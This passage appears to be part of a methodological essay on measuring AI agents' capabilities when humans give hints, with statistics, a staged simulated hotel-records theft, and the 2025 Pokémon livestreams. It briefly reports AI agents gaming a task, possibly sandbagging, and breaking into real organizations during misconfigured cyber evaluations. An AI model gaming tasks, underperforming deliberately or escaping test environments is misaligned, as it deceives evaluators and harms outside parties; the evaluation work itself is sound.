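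Evaluators should stop the run immediately if the agent may be able to reach systems outside the test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. Evaluators should cut the agent's network access before saving or diagnosing anything, even if this ruins the run. They can then preserve the logs, warn anyone the agent may have affected, and keep the test closed until someone has confirmed that the agent can't reach outside systems.

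## Separating the model's work from the helper's, and reporting it

Unlike a fair repair, a hint gives the agent new information about the task, so evaluators who give a hint have to find out how much of the agent's later success depended on it. A success after the hint doesn't show this, because the agent might have succeeded on another try without it.

### Testing a hint against a neutral message

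To measure the effect of a hint, evaluators can save a checkpoint where the agent got stuck and restore 30 copies of it. Ten copies continue with the hint, ten with a neutral message such as "Please continue with whatever step you think best", and ten with no message. The neutral message is needed because any message can help a stuck agent, for instance by interrupting a loop. Evaluators can measure how much the interruption helped by comparing the neutral-message runs with the no-message runs, and how much the hint's information added by comparing the hint runs with the neutral-message runs.

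All the copies need the same budget, which must cover the tokens they spend reading and thinking about the hint. *MedicalHarness* (2026) applies a similar rule when comparing scaffolds on medical tasks. The tasks, the model and the deadline stay the same, and any extra calls a scaffold makes to the model, for example to summarize the conversation, count toward the budget.

If the agent had stopped by itself, the copies without a message should start from just before that point, or they will have nothing to do. Evaluators should run the three conditions in mixed order, in case the company hosting the model changes something halfway through. A hint may suit one checkpoint unusually well, so it is better to run all three conditions from each of several checkpoints.

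Dokme and colleagues came close to this design in their experiment on recovering from errors. They wrote the help beforehand and restarted from the same saved states with each level of help. On the customer-service tasks, a repair plan raised the share of errors that agents corrected by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 14.9). They calculated the interval from 2,000 random samples of the tasks, keeping all runs of a task together because such runs tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons.

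The experiment had no neutral message, but most models did no better after the mildest help, a notice of the error, so receiving a message probably made little difference to them. The repair plans contained instructions as well as information. In the customer-service tasks, one instruction was to ask the user before correcting anything. With these plans, GPT-6.1-sol's full recoveries took a median of 15 model calls, compared with 11 when the hint gave only the error's location, so a repair plan can use up part of the agent's budget.

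### A five-stage example

Suppose an agent has to copy the customer records of a simulated hotel chain. It must get into a staff account, reach the booking server, find the password for a backup machine, take control of that machine, and copy the records out. Ten unaided runs all fail. The evaluators then restart the agent ten times at the beginning of each stage, and it succeeds 8, 5, 1, 6 and 7 times. Multiplying the rates gives a composed estimate for the whole task of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 1.7%.

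Stage three is the obvious obstacle, so they restart it 20 more times from the same state. Ten restarts begin with a neutral message and ten with the hint "Look at the scheduled jobs on the booking server."

| Message at stage three | Successes at stage three | Composed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 | 1.7% |
| Neutral | 3 of 10 | 5% |
| Hint | 6 of 10 | 10% |

The ten failed runs are consistent with the estimate of 1.7%. An agent with that success rate would fail all ten runs 84% of the time. Even an agent with a 10% success rate would do so about a third of the time.

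If the evaluators report only that the agent completed every stage of the attack, their report will be true for every row of the table. It would also be true of an agent that succeeded in only one of ten restarts at each of the five stages, which would have a composed estimate of 1 in 100,000.

The differences between the rows matter a lot if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 29% with no message, 64% with the neutral message and 88% with the hint. A short script could send the neutral message, so even an unskilled attacker could reach 64%.

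However, these figures come from very few runs. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce the difference between 1 in 10 and 6 in 10. Seven of those 20 restarts succeeded. If the hint had no effect, each of the 77,520 ways to choose seven restarts from 20 was equally likely. In 2,220 of them, or 2.9%, at most one success falls in the group without a message. Including results equally lopsided in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06, meaning that a hint with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time.

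The comparison with the neutral message is even weaker (p ≈ 0.37), so the experiment provides hardly any evidence that the information in the hint helped. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, evaluators would need nearly 50 restarts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

The evaluators tried the hint at stage three because the agent had done so badly there, but part of that result may have been bad luck. If so, the next ten restarts would probably have gone better even without help. Running a fresh group without a message alongside the other two would control for this.

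### What the helper knows

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he couldn't see anyone who knew the answer. His questioners were unknowingly making tiny movements when he reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw them.

Even without seeing its helper, an agent can infer from her improvised replies whether it is right. It can also infer this from her silence if she writes only when it is going wrong. Writing the hints beforehand and having a program send them at fixed points avoids most of these cues.

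Hindsight is harder to remove. Looking in the scheduled jobs seems an obvious suggestion to someone who knows the password is there. But without that knowledge, the scheduled jobs may be one of 32 equally likely places to look, and a hint that picks out the right one gives as much information as the correct answers to five yes-or-no questions. People who know how something turned out also tend to think they would have predicted it, so whoever wrote the hint may sincerely believe that any competent expert would have thought of it.

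A second helper, with similar skills but no knowledge of the solution, can test that belief. She reads the same logs and can send the same number of messages in the same amount of time. If the agent succeeds in 6 of 10 restarts with the informed helper and 5 of 10 with the uninformed one, an outside expert could probably have supplied most of the help. If it succeeds in only 1 of 10 with the uninformed helper, knowing the solution probably mattered more. The second helper learns the solution as soon as she sees a successful run, so evaluators then need a new person, which quickly becomes expensive.

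Every success after a hint is conditional on it, whoever gave it. Suppose the agent gets through stage three with a hint and completes the last two stages with no more help. The hint is still in its transcript during those stages, so evaluators can't say that it needed help only at stage three. Having learned that administrators leave passwords in scheduled jobs, the agent may look there again on the backup machine. If evaluators save the state after stage three and restart stage four from it, they need to label that state as including a hint. Otherwise, the hint's effect will be included in a success rate that looks unaided.

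### The Pokémon runs of 2025

Two livestreams in 2025 showed how hard it is to separate the model's work from the helper's without tests like these. In February, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a long Game Boy game in which the player explores a map and wins battles to earn badges. Claude was stuck in one part of the game for nearly 80 hours, according to Kapoor and colleagues. In March, Joel Zhang, an independent developer, began a similar stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the nearly identical Pokémon Blue.

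By April, Gemini was almost twice as far into the game as Claude after about a third as many actions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a post by Julian Bradshaw, argues that this didn't show which model was better. Both scaffolds gave the model information from the game's memory and used a second copy of the model as a critic. But Gemini got more detailed labels on its screenshots and a text map of the areas it had explored. Claude had a tool that walked it to any valid point on the screen, while Gemini mostly had to find its own way.

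Zhang also changed Gemini's scaffold as it played. On his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he wrote that these changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and that he gave it only one specific hint, which was to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. He gave that hint because of a bug in the game.

Bradshaw describes another intervention that sounds quite specific. When Gemini was lost in a maze, Zhang told it to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but it left anyway. He then gave it a pathfinder, a copy of the model that planned routes, and it got through. This suggests Gemini's problem was planning a route. But Zhang tried each kind of help in a single continuing game, so the success could have been luck. He could have checked by saving the game in the maze and restarting from that save several times, with and without the pathfinder.

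Gemini finished the game on May 2, after 813 hours. A second run, with a fixed scaffold and a newer version of the model, took 406.5 hours. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), calls this second run "fully autonomous". Zhang had promised to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini truly stuck, in which case he would improve the system and start the run again.

Since both the model and the scaffold had changed, nobody can say which of them saved the time. The second run also benefited from what Zhang had learned in the first, and its scaffold included an agent for the boulder puzzles near the end of the game. A count of interventions during the second run would not include this help, because Zhang gave it before the run began. According to Zhang's page, Claude's scaffold had also gone through refinements before its stream began, but viewers never saw them.

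As a test, Zhang removed the images from Gemini's input for part of the game, and it played about as well with text alone. Its performance therefore seems to have depended mostly on the scaffold turning the game into text, and very little on the model's ability to read the screen.

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the 2025 runs cannot be compared because they used different games, scaffolds and criteria. It introduces a benchmark that uses the same milestones in Pokémon Emerald for every agent. In a 2025 competition based on that benchmark, no model made real progress without an elaborate scaffold.

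Newer benchmarks allow more direct comparisons. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned the first badge in Pokémon Blue after 160,021 frames, or about 45 minutes of game time. GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. Kimi K3 got stuck before reaching the badge.

Even when all models use the same tools, their ranking may depend on which tools are chosen. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark. But *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found the same order for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in all three of its scaffold settings. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) cautiously compares models only within the same scaffold, and scaffolds only with the same model.

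### Whether assisted success should count

People who want to count assisted success argue that an attacker can help the agent too, so a test that forbids help measures a weaker threat than the real one. They also argue that the next model may not need the hint. *Beyond the Model* (2026) provides some indirect support for this second argument. On a benchmark of software bugs, complex scaffolds generally helped stronger models less than weaker ones, although the benefit didn't shrink steadily in every model family. Scaffolds and hints can both make up for something the model lacks, though they are different kinds of help.

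In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Pokémon Emerald with a minimal scaffold that provided the screen, the buttons and a text map of the surroundings. In a typical run, the model reached 98% of the milestones they tracked. Models in the 2025 competition had needed a lot of support to play the same game.

Opponents reply that evaluators, unlike attackers, know the answer. They also point out that choosing when to help takes skill, because someone has to notice that the agent's plan is hopeless, and perhaps that it has been since a wrong assumption six hours earlier.

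Kapoor and colleagues describe a March 2026 experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when they worked alone, submitting solutions that gamed the task. Claude Code succeeded with human guidance. Readers could take this success as an early sign of what agents will soon do alone, or credit it to the researchers who gave the guidance. Kapoor and colleagues favor human help in such tests but concede that it is hard to separate the agent's performance cleanly from the help.

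Supporters can answer both objections with experiments. They can use a helper who doesn't know the solution, to measure how much the agent's success depends on that knowledge. They can also send hints by a fixed rule, such as after 10 million tokens without a new milestone, so that the helper doesn't choose when to step in. If the agent still succeeds, both objections are much weaker.

Opponents might respond that the helper could perhaps have carried out the attack without the agent, and that a claim about the next model is only a forecast. Evaluators can test that model when it arrives, but by then its developer may be about to release it, leaving very little time to strengthen defenses.

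For decisions about safeguards, supporters of counting assisted success have the better argument, as long as the helper knew no more than a plausible attacker would. A company loses the same records whether the model or the helper thought of looking in the scheduled jobs. But assisted success shouldn't count toward a claim that an agent can work alone. It should count in a ranking of models only if every model received the same help.

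### What failure with help shows

Evaluators can learn much more about an agent's unaided ability from assisted failure than from assisted success. If help never makes an agent worse, its unaided success rate can't be higher than its assisted rate. Suppose all ten restarts with the hint had failed. An agent with a 26% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the evaluators could be fairly confident that both the assisted and unaided rates were below 26%. If six restarts with the hint succeed, the unaided rate could still be zero.

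This reasoning fails if the help makes the model perform worse. *Continual Harness* also tested a scaffold that repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and tools during the game. Gemini 3 Pro completed the game's milestones more efficiently with it. The much weaker Flash-Lite version reached 20% of the milestones with the minimal scaffold but only 3% to 13% with the more elaborate one. Someone who tested Flash-Lite only with the more elaborate scaffold would have underestimated it.

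An agent's failure with one kind of help also doesn't show that it would fail with another. Dokme and colleagues found 12 errors, out of 57 with a known fix, that no model they tried could repair even with a repair plan. But nine of the 12 were in the app tasks, which the researchers never gave to GPT-6.1-sol, their best model. The plans also left out any value that appeared only in the reference answer, so the agents may sometimes have lacked information they needed. A stronger model, or the same models with more generous plans, might have repaired some of these errors.

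A model may also fail because it refuses to act on the hint or deliberately underperforms. An attacker might be able to train the refusals away. So "the agent failed with this hint, at this budget, in ten attempts" is a much safer conclusion than "the agent can't do it".

### A filled-in report

A good report describes any help the model received next to the headline result. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) says the successful run took 27 hours and 14 minutes, and immediately adds that this includes six server restarts, which paused the game for about 20 minutes. It also says that four agents played as a team, on the Easy setting, by writing programs instead of using a screen and keyboard.

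*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that every agent result should come with a "Harness Card", a description of the scaffold. It acknowledges that disclosure may not stop people from choosing the scaffold that flatters their model. Long evaluations with human help need a similar description of what people did. For the hotel example, it could look like this:

| Item | Report |
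|---|---|
| Questions | How likely is the agent to copy the records alone? How much does one hint at stage three help? |
| Agent | Exact model version and scaffold, with all prompts and tools; full logs published |
| Unaided runs | 0 of 10 reached the goal, with 100 million tokens each; none got past stage three |
| Starting states for restarts | Stage one: the ordinary start. Stages two to five: states prepared by the evaluators, with a list of every password and file they supplied |
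| Restarts without help | 8, 5, 1, 6 and 7 successes in ten, with 20 million tokens each |
| Composed estimate without help | 1.7%. The uncertainty at stage three alone allows anything from 0.04% to 7.5% |
| Help | One message at the start of stage three: "Look at the scheduled jobs on the booking server." A program sent it |
| Who wrote the hint | The network's designer, who knew the solution |
| Results at stage three | No message: 1 of 10. Neutral message: 3 of 10. Hint: 6 of 10. All with 20 million tokens |
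| Composed estimate with help | 5% with the neutral message, 10% with the hint |
| Fisher's exact test, two-sided | Hint against no message: p = 0.06. Hint against neutral message: p = 0.37 |
| Repairs and exclusions | One restart at stage five resumed from a checkpoint after the host computer crashed; no runs excluded |
| Known weaknesses | The evaluators chose stage three after seeing its low result and ran no new group without a message. They didn't test a helper who lacked the solution |
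| Conclusion | The agent never completed the attack unaided, and its chance of doing so is probably below 10% if the prepared states are realistic. It completed each stage at least once in separate restarts. The hint may have helped at stage three, but the test was too small to show that it helped more than a neutral message |
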